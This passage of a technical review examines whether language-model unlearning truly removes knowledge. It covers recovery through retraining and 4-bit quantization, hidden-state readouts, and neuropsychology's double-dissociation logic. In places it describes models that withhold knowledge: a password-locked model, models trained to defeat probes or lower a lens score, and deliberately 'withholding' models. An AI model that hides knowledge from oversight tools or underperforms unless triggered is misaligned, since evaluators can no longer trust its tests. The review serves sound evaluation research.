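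The first retraining set contained the forgotten names, in questions such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. The second set contained none of them, so it can't have taught the model the answers. It probably made the model willing to answer that kind of question again. This is good evidence that the names were still in the model, but it also means the choice of retraining text partly determines which facts return.

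### Knowledge that returns without training

Forgotten knowledge can also return when someone compresses a model. Companies often store each weight with fewer bits so that a model takes up less memory, which means rounding every weight to one of a small number of values. With 4 bits there are 16 values and with 8 bits there are 256. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, rounded models that had unlearned MUSE's BBC articles and then asked about the articles' content:

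| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9 | 66.4 | 54.4 |
| Retain-only | 33.1 | – | 36.0 |
| Gradient difference | 28.9 | 26.9 | 50.1 |
| NPO with a retain term | 46.1 | 44.2 | 51.4 |

The gradient difference model has a residue score of −0.14 at full precision and 0.77 at 4 bits, with the original and retain-only models rounded too. Zhang and colleagues report that methods designed to protect other abilities left an average of 21 per cent of the knowledge before 4-bit rounding and 83 per cent after it. These averages appear to divide each score by the original model's. On that scale, the retain-only model scores 52 per cent even though it never saw the articles, so the residue score is a better guide.

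Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that unlearning changes the weights too little for the changes to survive rounding. If the largest weight in a group is 200, the 4-bit values are 25 apart and the 8-bit values about 1.6 apart. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 3 to 5. At 4 bits both numbers round to 0, so the change disappears. At 8 bits they round to 3.1 and 4.7, so it survives.

Measurements support part of this. *QUAIL* (2026) compares a model before and after unlearning by gradient difference and finds that 83 per cent of the weights were unchanged. The average change was about 0.00003, while adjacent 4-bit values were 0.27 apart. At 4 bits, at least 99.9 per cent of the weights rounded to the same value as in the original. But 99 per cent also did so at 8 bits, even though Zhang and colleagues found that the forgetting survived at that precision.

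Yuan and Yuan (2026) give a fuller explanation in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*. Small changes should normally survive rounding on average. If unlearning moves every weight by a hundredth of the gap between two adjacent rounded values, about one weight in a hundred crosses a rounding boundary and moves by the whole gap. Across millions of weights, the total change is about the same as before rounding.

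This averaging fails if the weights that moved were all close to zero. Yuan and Yuan found that two widely used unlearning programs can cause this because they store weights in a 16-bit format and round to the nearest storable value after every training step. Near 0.02, the storable values are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight changed by 0.00001 rounds back to its old value, however often the program repeats the step. Near 0.001, they are only 0.000008 apart, so the same step moves the weight. The programs left 83 to 95 per cent of the weights unchanged, and rounding to a coarse 4-bit format then removed most of the effect of the changes to weights near zero.

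Yuan and Yuan replaced nearest-value rounding during unlearning with random rounding, which goes up or down with probabilities that preserve the average. They stopped the unlearning before the models became too damaged to compare, and measured how closely each model could repeat the news articles:

| Model | Full precision | 4 bits | Residue score at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.0 | 46.8 | 1 |
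| Retain-only | 20.0 | 20.0 | 0 |
| Unlearned, nearest-value rounding | 9.1 | 34.0 | 0.52 |
| Unlearned, random rounding | 10.8 | 12.8 | −0.27 |

Random rounding also produced larger changes overall, so the location of the changes may not be the only cause. In a single-run check, raising the learning rate also prevented most of the knowledge from returning. Rounding does not restore knowledge after every unlearning method. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit rounding raised SimNPO's score for repeating the news text from 8.0 to 37.6 but lowered RMU's from 27.2 to 21.8, close to the retain-only model's 20.1.

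Rounding a model's weights adds no information about a BBC article, so it avoids the main difficulty with retraining, which always supplies some new information. If a rounded unlearned model shows more knowledge of the article than a rounded retain-only model, that knowledge must already have been in the unlearned weights. If it shows no such knowledge, that is much weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, because the changes made by unlearning may have been large enough to survive rounding.

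### Predicting recovery from hidden states

Retraining takes much longer than reading hidden states, so it would help if a readout could predict the result. Song and colleagues tested this in August 2026 with a score called J-Access. It uses the Jacobian lens, which estimates what the later layers would make of a hidden state:

1. Run the model on ordinary text and measure how a tiny change to each number in one layer's hidden state affects the hidden states at a chosen later layer.
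2. Average these effects over many texts. The result is a table of numbers, the Jacobian matrix, that describes what the layers in between usually do.
3. Multiply the hidden state under test by this matrix to estimate the form it would take at the later layer.
4. Convert the result into a score for every token, as the model does after its last layer, and rank the tokens.

The logit lens skips the first three steps, so it assumes that every layer uses the same format. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, and the model's final step uses the first as the score for "romance" and the second as the score for "historical". If the later layers usually swap the two numbers, the logit lens will decode the state (3, 1) as "romance", while the Jacobian lens will convert it to (1, 3) and decode it as "historical". But the Jacobian lens's matrix is an average over ordinary text, so the lens can still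 be wrong about a question that the later layers process unusually.

To calculate J-Access, Song and colleagues ask questions that refer to a forgotten TOFU author without naming them. A question counts as a hit if any piece of the name is among the lens's top ten tokens at any of the chosen layers and positions. They leave out questions where the model outputs part of the name, because ordinary tests would catch those. The original and retain-only models answer the remaining questions too, and the residue formula puts the three hit rates on one scale.

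Song and colleagues scored 398 public models made with eight unlearning methods. The median score was 0.69, and 85 per cent of the models had a higher hit rate than the retain-only model. After a correction for the number of tests, 73 per cent were significantly higher, which is a more useful figure because a model with no trace of the authors would exceed the retain-only model about half the time by chance. The methods differed widely, with a median score of 0.00 for NPO and 1.00 for ordinary training on "I don't know".

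They then retrained a sample of these models on questions about some of the forgotten authors and tested them on others. They gave the retain-only model the same training. They counted a fact as revived if the word overlap between the model's answer and the true answer rose from below half the original model's level to at least half that level. Excess revival is the proportion of facts revived in an unlearned model minus the proportion revived in the retain-only model. They also counted the training steps until the average probability of the true answers reached half its level in the original model.

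| What J-Access predicts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Steps to recover | −0.70 |
| Excess revival | +0.35 |
| Excess revival, adjusted for TOFU's measures of forgetting and general ability | +0.33 |
| Excess revival among models made with the same method | +0.45 |
| The same, with a score that also looks for words from the answers | +0.71 |
| Excess revival among models with a forget quality above 0.01 | +0.18 |

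The −0.70 is the strongest result for the basic score, but differences in forgetting could also explain it, since a model that had forgotten less to begin with would start closer to the halfway mark and need fewer steps. The paper adjusts for these differences when it predicts excess revival, but gives no adjusted figure for the number of steps. The +0.18 is also discouraging, because a developer most needs a warning about models that already pass the usual tests.

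J-Access did not usefully predict which facts would return. Song and colleagues measured the probability that a randomly chosen fact that returned scored higher than a randomly chosen fact that did not, which is 0.5 for guessing. J-Access reached 0.504 in the planned analysis and 0.555 in a variant. The best predictor, the probability that the model gave the true answer before retraining, reached only 0.582.

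### Did unlearning close a shared path?

Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning closes a retrieval path shared by many facts but leaves the facts in place. If so, retraining on a few authors reopens the path for all of them. J-Access would measure how firmly the path is closed in the whole model, and the course of the retraining would determine which facts come back first.

Yoon and colleagues' experiment fits the idea of a shared path, since practice at naming remembered authors brought back the names of forgotten ones. But the failure to predict single facts is weak support for it, because noisy measurements could cause that failure even if each fact had its own trace and no path were shared. Suppose the random error in one fact's score is ten times as large as the real differences between facts. Ranking the facts by their scores would then be barely better than guessing. An average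 over 100 facts would have only a tenth of that error, so it could still separate one model from another.

The measure of revival adds further noise. An answer counts as revived or lost depending on whether it shares more or less than half as many words with the truth as the original model's answer does, so a small difference in wording could decide the outcome. The basic score also checks for the author's name, which is the same for all 20 questions about that author, so it would be poor at distinguishing one fact about Montenegro from another. Checking for words from the answers should fix this, but item-level prediction remained close to chance.

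Facts may also return together because they share weights. *Falling towards Forgetfulness* (Stone and Jupp, 2008) discusses simple linear networks that learn a set of associations, then partly lose all of them when random noise changes the weights. Retraining on some associations improves the others, because every association depends on all the weights and the retraining moves those weights back towards their old values. The noise damaged the stored associations themselves, and these networks have no separate access path that retraining could reopen.

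Repeating the retraining would help separate these explanations. A researcher could retrain fresh copies of one unlearned model on the same authors in a different order, and then on different authors. If the same facts returned every time, they would be determined by something in the unlearned model that the readouts do not capture. If the facts changed with the choice of authors, the retraining data would determine which ones returned, as Song and colleagues' account implies. If they changed even when only the order changed, no measurement of the unlearned model could predict them well.

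### Training a model to lower its score

A developer might try to make unlearning more thorough by training the model to lower its J-Access score. Song and colleagues added a penalty for a high score to an unlearning method and ran each setting three times. They compared the results with models that the Unlearning Depth Score, which uses activation patching, had rated as deeply or shallowly erased:

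| Model | J-Access | Depth score | Facts revived |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.67 | 0.75 | 28.3% |
| Penalty of 5 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 34.7% |
| Penalty of 10 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 38.7% |
| Gradient difference, deep | 0.09 | 0.97 | 2.5% |
| RMU, deep | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0% |
| Gradient difference, shallow | 0.62 | 0.34 | 80.0% |
| RMU, shallow | 0.59 | 0.17 | 69.5% |
| DPO with "I don't know" | 0.15 | 0.81 | 2.0% |

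The penalty lowered J-Access, but the model recovered more facts after retraining. Song and colleagues conclude that the model learned to hide its knowledge from the lens. That would explain why the score fell without better erasure, but not why recovery increased, since a hidden fact should be only as easy to relearn as before. The penalty may have interfered with the rest of the unlearning. It also lowered the model's general ability from 0.53 to 0.47. J-Access fell only modestly, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if training pushed it close to zero.

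The table also gives a reason for caution when using J-Access to compare different methods. The model with no penalty had a higher score than the shallow gradient difference model, yet far fewer of its facts returned. The depth score separated those two correctly, but elsewhere similar depth scores went with very different recovery rates. Models that scored 0.75 to 0.78 recovered 28 to 39 per cent of the facts, while one that scored 0.81 recovered only 2 per cent.

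Training a model against a readout doesn't always make the knowledge easier to recover. PARS, the method from *Do LLMs Really Forget?* that trains a model to defeat probes on several layers, was harder to reverse than other methods. After 75 steps of retraining on a small part of MUSE's news articles, a model unlearned with PARS scored 61 per cent lower at repeating the text, and 19 per cent lower on questions about its content, than one unlearned with SAM, which is designed to resist relearning. PARS trains its probes to find the knowledge while the model is unlearning it, so hiding the knowledge from one readout would not be enough to defeat them. But PARS also shows signs of over-unlearning, and a model damaged in this way may be slow to learn anything.

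### What fast and slow relearning can show

An unlearned model may relearn a fact quickly even if no trace of it survives. It may know related facts that make the forgotten one easier to learn, or it may be good at learning short biographies from a few examples. The retain-only model, which was never trained on the fact, has the same related knowledge and much the same general skill, so giving it the same training should show how much these contribute. If the unlearned model learns the fact faster, and the difference is larger than the variation between several retain-only models, that is evidence of a trace.

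Slow relearning is harder to interpret. In *Memory Self-Regeneration*, Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025) took image generators that had unlearned nudity and retrained them on a few nude pictures. The share of test prompts that produced nudity rose from 20 to 68 per cent in the model unlearned with a method called ESD. It rose from 0 to 7 per cent with a second method, ED, and stayed at 0 with a third, SH. The paper calls the quickly reversed forgetting "short-term" and the other kind "long-term". But ED and SH had also made the models' ordinary pictures much worse. On FID, a measure of image quality where lower is better, the original model scored 17 and the ESD model 18, while the ED model scored 233 and the SH model 129. Models this damaged might relearn slowly even if traces of the concept remained.

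Some developers deliberately make models hard to retrain. Deeb and Roger tested one such method, RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's hidden states on harmful text. After trying many learning rates and training lengths, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by retraining the original model. They could easily have missed this if they had tried only one combination of settings. Each model therefore needs its own search for the best settings, and the search should be equally thorough for the retain-only model.

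The retain-only model can't reveal whether unlearning has made a model slow to learn in general, because it never went through unlearning. To check this, a researcher can give both models some new facts of the same kind, such as the biographies of newly invented authors. Suppose the models need these numbers of steps:

| Model | Forgotten facts | New facts |
|---|---|---|
| Retain-only | 100 | 100 |
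| Unlearned | 100 | 200 |

The unlearned model shows no savings on the forgotten facts alone. But it learns them twice as fast as new facts, and the retain-only model doesn't, so the unlearned model probably still has a trace of them. The model serves as its own baseline here, as the patient PH did when he learned true names more easily than false ones. This comparison is also the best available check for knowledge from a model's main training, when no retain-only model exists. The new facts then have to be as easy to learn as the forgotten ones, which is difficult to confirm without a model that knows neither.

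Traces of a fact can also remain when retraining on other facts fails to bring it back. Stone and Jupp proved that if a network forgets because its weights shrink towards zero, retraining it on some associations makes it worse at the others. Deeb and Roger point out that unlearning might hide each fact in a different part of the model, so uncovering some wouldn't uncover the rest. In these cases, retraining directly on the missing facts could still reveal savings. If the facts left out of retraining don't return, researchers should therefore also run the simpler test of how quickly the model relearns them.

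## What a double dissociation can and cannot show

An unlearned model that fails the direct question but relearns the fact faster than it learns a new one has failed one test of the fact and passed another. Psychologists call this pattern a dissociation. PH showed one when he couldn't say whose face he saw but learned its true name more easily than a false one. The indirect test may just be easier, so a dissociation doesn't prove that the two tests depend on different things, such as stored knowledge and the ability to retrieve it.

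### One memory and two thresholds

Suppose a patient's memory of a face has a strength between 0 and 1. The patient needs a strength of 0.5 to name the person, but only 0.2 to show a larger skin response to that face than to a stranger's.

| Strength of the memory | Names the person | Skin responds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.3 | No | Yes |
| 0.1 | No | No |

The patient with a memory strength of 0.3 seems to have covert recognition because the memory is weak, not cut off, and the skin response is the more sensitive test. Farah and colleagues' damaged face network showed covert recognition for much the same reason.

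Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, compare this with a damaged knee. Someone with a bad knee may walk normally but be unable to run. Both depend on the knee, but running puts more demand on it.

With these thresholds, anyone who can name a face also has the skin response. A person who named a face without it would show that the two tests differ in more than difficulty.

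### Naming a face without the skin response

Tranel and Damasio, working with Hanna Damasio, described four such people in 1995. All four had damage to the ventromedial frontal lobes (the lower middle part) on both sides of the brain. They identified familiar faces normally, but their skin responses did not distinguish familiar faces from unfamiliar ones. Some patients with damage further back, in the occipital and temporal lobes, show the opposite pattern:

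| Damage | Identifies familiar faces | Skin response distinguishes them |
|---|---|---|
| Occipitotemporal | No | Yes |
| Ventromedial frontal | Yes | No |

The two groups form a double dissociation. A single strength with two fixed thresholds cannot produce both groups' results. If the skin response needs less strength than naming, the frontal patients should have it, since they can name the faces. If it needs more, the occipitotemporal patients should not have it, since they cannot name them.

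Tranel and Damasio conclude that the brain processes the emotional value of a face and the facts about the person in separate, parallel systems. Their results fit that account, but they also fit one in which both tests use the same memory. Let s be the strength of the memory and q the condition of the route from recognition to the sweat glands, where 1 is undamaged. Naming still requires s to be at least 0.5, and the skin response now requires s × q to be at least 0.2:

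| Patient | s | q | s × q | Names the person | Skin responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occipitotemporal | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Frontal | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | Yes | No |

In this account, the occipitotemporal patient still has only a weak memory, which the more sensitive test detects. The frontal patients' results therefore show that the tests differ in more than difficulty, but covert recognition in prosopagnosia could still be a remnant of ordinary recognition.

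The frontal patients also show that a flat skin response is poor evidence of ignorance, since they could identify the faces. Their skin might not have responded to anything, which a researcher could check with a sudden loud noise.

### The inference step by step

Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955, as Davies (2010) recounts in *Double Dissociation*. Damage to the temporal lobes made it harder to tell things apart by sight. Teuber argued that finding touch unaffected would not prove the damage was specific to vision, because the ability to tell things apart by sight might be more vulnerable than the ability to do so by touch. Better evidence would be a second patient, with damage elsewhere, who had trouble telling things apart by touch but not by sight.

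Later researchers used the same pattern to argue for separate components of the mind, and many of them dropped Teuber's requirement that the two patients have damage in different places. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Before their injuries, both patients' minds had the same basic structure.
2. An injury can weaken or remove parts of that structure but can't add new ones.
3. If both tests depended on a single resource, the patient with more of it would do at least as well on both.
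4. Patient A does better than patient B on one test, and B does better than A on the other.
5. The patients must therefore differ in more than the amount of one resource.
6. The best explanation is that they have damage to different components, each of which matters to only one of the tests.

The fifth statement follows from the third and fourth. The sixth doesn't, because other kinds of damage could also make the patients differ in more than one way. Tim Shallice gave a simple example in 1988. One person has a blind area 15 degrees from the centre of vision but sees normally at 9 degrees, and another has the reverse. This is a double dissociation, but the damage is to different places on one continuous map of the visual field, not to separate modules.

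Shallice also showed why the argument has to compare the two patients on the same test. Suppose that scores on test I hold up under mild damage and then collapse, while scores on test II fall steadily:

| Patient | Test I | Test II |
|---|---|---|
| A, with mild damage | 95 | 70 |
| B, with severe damage | 5 | 20 |

A does better on test I than on test II, and B does the reverse, but A beats B on both tests. Different amounts of damage to one resource can explain all four scores, so the pattern only looks like a double dissociation.

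Shallice graded dissociations by how clearly the two scores differ. In a classical dissociation, the patient is within the normal range on one test and impaired on the other. In a strong dissociation, the patient does very much better on one test but need not be normal on it. Even two opposite classical dissociations may not be enough because, as Davies points out, one of the differences between the patients could be too small to be statistically reliable.

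In the face experiments, researchers have to compare patients with each other on each measure, because they can't compare a percentage of faces named with a change in skin conductance. The frontal patients were better at naming faces, and the occipitotemporal patients' skin responses better distinguished familiar faces from unfamiliar ones, so the results cross over.

### When more of a resource lowers a score

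Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argue that a single process can produce a double dissociation if strengthening it improves one score and lowers the other. For example, half-recognising a face might be more exciting than recognising it easily, so the skin response would shrink as recognition improved. A single process would then explain why one patient is better at naming faces and another has the larger skin response.

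Dunn and Kirsner ask instead for a reversed association, in which the two scores rise together in one comparison and move in opposite directions in another. Here is an example with invented scores:

| Patient's damage | Naming | Skin response |
|---|---|---|
| Both areas | 10 | 5 |
| Occipitotemporal only | 20 | 60 |
| Frontal only | 90 | 10 |

Naming improves from the first patient to the second and again to the third, but the skin response rises and then falls. If better recognition always reduced the skin response, the first patient, who has damage to both areas and the lowest naming score, would have the largest skin response instead of the smallest.

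The reversed association also depends on an assumption, because it rules out a single process only if strengthening that process always moves a given score in the same direction. Kadlec and van Rooij set this out in *Beyond Existence*, a response to Dunn and Kirsner's later paper *What can we infer from double dissociations?* (2003). Suppose that half-recognition excites the patient, while easy recognition and no recognition both leave the patient calm. A single process could then produce all three rows.

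Kadlec and van Rooij also correct Dunn and Kirsner's claim that only independent processes can produce a reversed association. Suppose a test score is the sum of two processes, p₁ + p₂, and that p₂ always equals −p₁². The score is then:

p₁ − p₁²

Suppose a test score is the product of the strengths of two processes, p₁ and p₂, and p₂ always equals 1 − p₁. The score is 0.16 when p₁ is 0.2, 0.25 when p₁ is 0.5, and 0.09 when p₁ is 0.9. It rises and then falls, even though strengthening either process while holding the other fixed would raise it. If another test depends only on p₁, the two scores will form a reversed association. There are two processes, but nobody could damage one without changing the other.

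Even when a pattern requires more than one changing parameter, it may come from a single system. *State trace analysis* (Ashby and Bamber, 2022) examines a method that plots performance on one task against performance on another. If the points all fall on one curve, a single changing parameter may be enough to explain them. If they fill an area, at least two parameters must be changing. The method counts these parameters but can't show how many systems they belong to.

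Ashby and Bamber use a standard model of how people sort objects into categories to show that varying one parameter of one system can create a reversed association. Varying the parameter for how much attention people give to one feature produces a curve that turns back. The curve keeps going in the same direction if only the parameter for how easily people tell objects apart varies, and varying both parameters spreads the points over an area.

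### Opposite impairments in one network

Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, examined a network that reads words aloud by way of their meanings. It was meant to explain patients such as these two, whose scores Bullinaria gives in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*:

| Patient | Concrete words read correctly | Abstract words read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| CAV | 36% | 55% |
| PW | 67% | 13% |

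PW was better than CAV at concrete words but worse at abstract ones. Plaut's network showed the same pattern without separate components for the two kinds of word, so the pattern alone doesn't show that the brain has them.

The network first uses a word's spelling to form a rough version of its meaning, which a loop of further connections then corrects. Removing 20 per cent of the connections from the spelling units severely impaired the reading of abstract words but largely spared concrete ones. Removing 70 per cent of the connections from the meaning units into the correcting loop impaired the reading of concrete words more than abstract ones.

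Both sets of connections help with every word, but to different degrees. In this network, concrete words have more features of meaning than abstract words. The loop can use these features to repair a poor first version, so damage to the first stage affects concrete words less. Abstract words rely more on the first version being right.

Bullinaria accepts Plaut's result and thinks the remaining disagreement is mostly about whether to call the two damaged locations "modules". The two locations have different functions, so a double dissociation can still be a sign of some division of labour. But one location makes a rough version of a word's meaning and the other corrects it, which nobody could have inferred from one patient reading concrete words better and the other reading abstract words better.

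Malharin and colleagues tried a simpler network with only letter units and meaning units. They made 100 damaged copies at each level of damage, removing between 10 and 80 per cent of the connections at random. When they damaged the connections from letters to meanings, most copies became worse at abstract words, but some became worse at concrete words. Damage to the connections among the meaning units nearly always harmed concrete words more.

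They count the mixed result as a double dissociation from damage to a single set of connections. But they compared the two kinds of word within each copy and did not check whether one copy did better than another on one kind and worse on the other. Since they chose the connections at random, some of the differences may also be due to chance.

### Opposite impairments by chance

In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (1998) argue that chance alone can produce a double dissociation. They trained a network to form English plurals and past tenses, then made 1,065 damaged copies, each with a random 3 per cent of its connections removed. Although the damage was equally severe, some copies did well on irregular nouns and badly on regular verbs, while others did the reverse. Juola and Plunkett see these copies as the extremes of ordinary variation, and suggest that the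 patients reported in journals are mostly extreme in the same way.

Some of this variation comes from the small number of irregular nouns. The undamaged network got only 20 of them right, so each noun a copy lost lowered its score by 5 percentage points.

A larger experiment gives an idea of how rare such pairs are. Davies reports that Plunkett and Bandelow, in *Stochastic approaches to understanding dissociations in inflectional morphology*, damaged a similar network in 13,720 random ways. By their strictest definition, a damaged network had to keep at least 95 per cent of its original performance on one kind of verb and no more than 50 per cent on the other. In 126 cases regular verbs survived and irregular ones did not. The reverse happened once. The probability that two randomly chosen networks would form a double dissociation is therefore about:

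2 × (126 / 13,720) × (1 / 13,720) ≈ 1.3 in a million

Chance is thus a very poor explanation for two patients picked at random, but a much better one if a researcher searched through thousands and reported the two most striking, since Plunkett and Bandelow found both patterns by searching.

Chance is also a less plausible explanation for the frontal patients' results, because all four had the same kind of damage and showed the same pattern. If the pattern were due to random variation, some of them should have had a normal skin response. Chance is harder to rule out for the other half of the double dissociation, because Tranel and Damasio attribute covert responses to only some patients with occipitotemporal damage.

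### The defence of the inference

Davies, who had already discussed such inferences with the neuropsychologist Max Coltheart in *Inference and Explanation in Cognitive Neuropsychology* (2003), accepts that a double dissociation can't prove that two components are separate. But evidence in other sciences doesn't prove theories either. Researchers should ask how much better one theory explains the evidence than another, which Davies expresses with Bayes' theorem:

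new odds = old odds × P(double dissociation if separate) / P(double dissociation if single)

Suppose that random damage produced a double dissociation in 130 of every million pairs if the network had separate components, and in 1.3 if it had a single one. Observing a double dissociation would then multiply the odds of separate components over a single component by 100. Someone who had thought a single component 1,000 times more likely would still think it 10 times more likely.

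The figure of 130 is invented, and Davies only suggests how researchers might estimate the real one, so in practice the size of the shift is often a matter of judgement. The defence still answers the objection that a double dissociation is worthless because other explanations exist. Plaut's network provides one such explanation, but researchers can still prefer separate components if these explain the rest of the evidence better.

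Davies also argues that knowing where the damage is can strengthen the inference, even when the theory is about the mind and not the brain. If all the patients with one pattern have damage in one place and all those with the other pattern have it somewhere else, random damage to a single network is a less likely explanation.

### Answers and readouts in language models

For a language model, the two measures can be its answer and a readout of its hidden states. The readout can succeed when the model does not give the answer. For example, PIR could still pick out the right option when the prompt to Dingeto's password-locked model contained no password.

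The opposite case is the model that Dingeto trained to defeat PIR. It could still answer when the trigger was present, but without the trigger it failed to answer and PIR found almost nothing. This is not a perfect match for the frontal patients, because they named the same faces that produced no skin conductance response, while the model's successful answers and PIR's failure come from different prompts.

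Huang and Chang's vision model comes closer to a double dissociation, with two sets of layers in place of two groups of patients. A probe decoded the count well from layers where the count didn't affect the answer, and poorly from layers where it did.

A readout can miss a usable fact even if nobody has trained the model to hide it. Suppose that the model's hidden state for an author is two numbers, and that the signs of the numbers are the same for historical novelists and different for romance writers:

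| Hidden state | Genre |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Historical |
| (−1, −1) | Historical |
| (1, −1) | Romance |
| (−1, 1) | Romance |

The average hidden state is (0, 0) for both genres, so a readout that depends on a difference between averages, as PIR does, could not tell them apart. The next layer can easily separate them, for example with one unit that activates when the two numbers add up to more than 1 and another that activates when they add up to less than −1. The model would then name every author's genre correctly, even though this readout had found nothing in the earlier layer.

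A model can therefore fail to state a fact that a readout finds, or state a fact that the readout misses, so a readout that finds nothing does not prove that the fact is gone. This conclusion is safer than most conclusions from patients because it doesn't depend on a theory of how the model is organised. It needs only one counterexample to the rule "if the readout finds nothing, the fact is gone", and Dingeto's model is one.

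A readout that finds nothing can still be evidence that a fact has been removed. If a readout finds nothing in 95 per cent of models that lack the fact and in 10 per cent of models that have it, then finding nothing multiplies the odds that the fact is gone by 95/10, or 9.5. But if developers have trained the models against this readout, it might also find nothing in 95 per cent of the models that still have the fact. The factor would then be 95/95, or 1, and finding nothing would not be evidence of removal.

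The objections to double dissociations in patients also apply to comparisons between models:

- **Difficulty.** A readout may detect a trace too weak to produce an answer.
- **Direction.** More knowledge can lower a score, as when a model avoids the right answer so reliably that it does worse than guessing. Mixing honest and evasive models could therefore produce a reversed association even if they differed only in how much they knew and in whether they hid it.
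- **Chance.** If a researcher probes 16 layers in each of 100 models that know nothing, about 16 of the 1,600 scores will pass a cut-off that chance exceeds once in 100 tries. Choosing the layer in advance and repeating the unlearning from new random starting points would reduce this risk.

### Where the fact is stored

A double dissociation between answers and readouts separates two measures, but both may depend on the same stored fact. If a value in a middle layer supplies Carmen Montenegro's genre, two changes could produce the dissociation without altering that value. Training the later layers to refuse would block the answer but leave the readout intact. Changing how the hidden state represents the genre could make the readout fail but leave the answer intact, provided the later layers could still use the new form.

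Looking inside the model doesn't always settle whether two abilities are separate either. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, compared ten tasks in five language models. Half required correct language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and half required abilities such as reasoning or knowledge of the world. For each task, they looked for a circuit, a small part of the model that can perform the task even when they disrupt everything outside it.

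The circuits for language tasks shared few parts with the circuits for the other tasks, but they also shared few parts with one another, so there was no sign of a single language system. Hanna and colleagues then tested how well each circuit could perform the other tasks. The circuits for language tasks did better on other language tasks than on reasoning or knowledge, so the two groups of abilities looked separate by this measure.

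## A test of removal, step by step, with a worked example

Each test of an unlearned model can give a misleading result, so an evaluator has to combine several tests and decide how to combine them before seeing the scores. The procedure below is a synthesis, and no published study has run all of it. *Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) comes closest, with several tests on small models whose knowledge was known in advance.

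### Choosing the claim and the limits

The evaluator first chooses which of the four claims about removal to test: the model fails direct questions about the fact, no question can elicit it, the hidden states don't contain it, or the model relearns it no faster than it learns a new fact. The evaluator also decides in advance how much remaining knowledge and how much damage to other abilities are acceptable.

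These limits have to be achievable. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, taught invented facts to nine small models, with five random seeds each. They set fixed limits for a successful removal, which an unlearning method could have met only by luck. The retain-only model met all of them in only 1 of the 45 cases. Even the original model failed the limit for recall of the retained facts in 41 cases, because it had never learned them well enough.

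### Two sets of facts, each forgotten in turn

Some facts are harder to unlearn than others. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) replaced TOFU's usual forget set with easier or harder examples, and the same methods with the same settings gave different results. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) attributes the difficulty to how strongly the model has memorised the examples and how entangled they are with the retained data in its internal representations. The evaluator should therefore build two sets of facts, A and B, that match on both factors, as well as on type of fact and answer length.

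Matching is never perfect, so the evaluator also crosses the sets. One copy of the original model unlearns A and keeps B, and another unlearns B and keeps A. Suppose that B is easier than A by 0.10 on some test, and that unlearning lowers the score by 0.30:

| Model | Score on A | Score on B | Kept set minus forgotten set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy that unlearned A | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Copy that unlearned B | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

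The first copy alone would overstate the effect and the second would understate it, but their average is 0.30, the true effect. Each set also needs its own retain-only model, one trained without A and the other without B.

Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, used a partly similar design. They wrote two sets of questions about the same scientific claims, made a model unlearn one set, and tested it on both. They crossed the wording and not the facts, so a thorough method should have lowered both scores. These are the percentages of exact answers from OLMo-3-7B on computer science claims, with gradient difference as the unlearning method:

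| Model | First question set | Second question set |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.2 | 89.2 |
| Unlearned on the first set | 58.2 | 88.2 |
| Unlearned on the second set | 78.4 | 83.6 |

Paul and colleagues conclude that forgetting hardly spreads to the other set. The middle row supports this, but in the last row, where the model was supposed to unlearn the second set, that set fell by only 5.6 points while the first fell by 15.9. The first set was evidently easier to disrupt. Averaged over both directions, the targeted set fell by 20.8 points and the other by 8.4, so about two-fifths of the forgetting carried over.

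### Comparison models with known contents

Four comparison models help the evaluator to interpret the unlearned model's scores:

| Model | How to make it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Train on all the data | Gives the score for intact knowledge |
| Retain-only | Repeat the training without the forget set | Measures guessing, inference and anything the test itself teaches |
| Withholding | Train the original to withhold the facts while they stay in its weights | Checks that the test can detect hidden facts |
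| Damaged | Add random changes to the original's weights until its direct score matches the unlearned model's | Shows what general damage looks like on the test |

Kaleem built the first three. The original models, based on GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B, had learned the birth cities of 108 invented people, and the unlearned models had to forget the cities of 48 of those people. To make the withholding models, Kaleem applied NPO but froze every layer below a chosen one. The hidden states below that layer stayed identical to the original model's, so the facts still had to be there.

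Direct and reworded questions barely distinguished the withholding models from the retain-only model, scoring 0.51 to 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 means no difference and 1 means complete separation. Readouts, the logit lens and relearning scored 0.65 to 1.00, so these tests can detect at least this kind of hiding.

Kaleem then tested ordinary unlearned models. The results for Qwen3, on the same scale as the residue score, were:

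| Model | Readout | Relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding | 0.78 to 1.00 | 1.3 to 3.2 |
| NPO | 0.01 to 0.11 | 0.70 to 0.84 |
| RMU | 0.00 | 3.2 |

NPO and RMU appear to have removed the facts when tested by the readout, but not when tested by relearning. Kaleem takes this as evidence that facts can leave the hidden states while something in the weights still speeds up relearning. That is plausible, but the relearning scores are less reliable than they look. The original model already answered every question, so it had little to gain from retraining, which makes the top of the scale unstable. For NPO, relearning separated the unlearned models from the retain-only model by only 0.58 to 0.61, and Kaleem retrained one retain-only model.

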